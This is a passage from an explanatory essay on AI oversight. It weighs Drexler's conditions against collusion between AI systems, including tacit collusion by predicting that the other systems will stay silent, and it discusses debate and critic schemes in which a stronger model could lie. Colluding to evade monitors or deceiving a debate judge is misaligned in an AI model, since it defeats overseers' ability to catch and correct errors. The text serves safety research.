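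The other weakness is repeated contact between systems. Drexler had in mind systems that answer questions, where developers control what information each one receives. Many agents now work for hours on shared files and servers, where they can find one another's messages.

Very capable systems might be able to collude without communicating, by reasoning about one another, if each can predict that the others will stay silent as long as it does. That would require accurate predictions about systems with different designs and tasks, and a system that guessed wrong might be the one that gets caught. How hard these predictions would be for systems much smarter than today's is an open question, so Drexler's conditions make collusion less likely but don't rule it out.

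Debate between two copies of one model does badly by Drexler's criteria because it has only two players, they have the same weights, and each sees every statement the other makes. Irving and colleagues had a good reason to use the same weights, since a debater much stronger than its opponent could tell lies that the opponent can't refute. A critic of similar ability from another developer would be less likely to collude. But in preliminary tests by Kenton and colleagues, outside critics that didn't learn alongside Alice worked no better than having no critic. Training two different models together might produce a critic that is independent and keeps up, but storing separate weights would double the memory that training needs.
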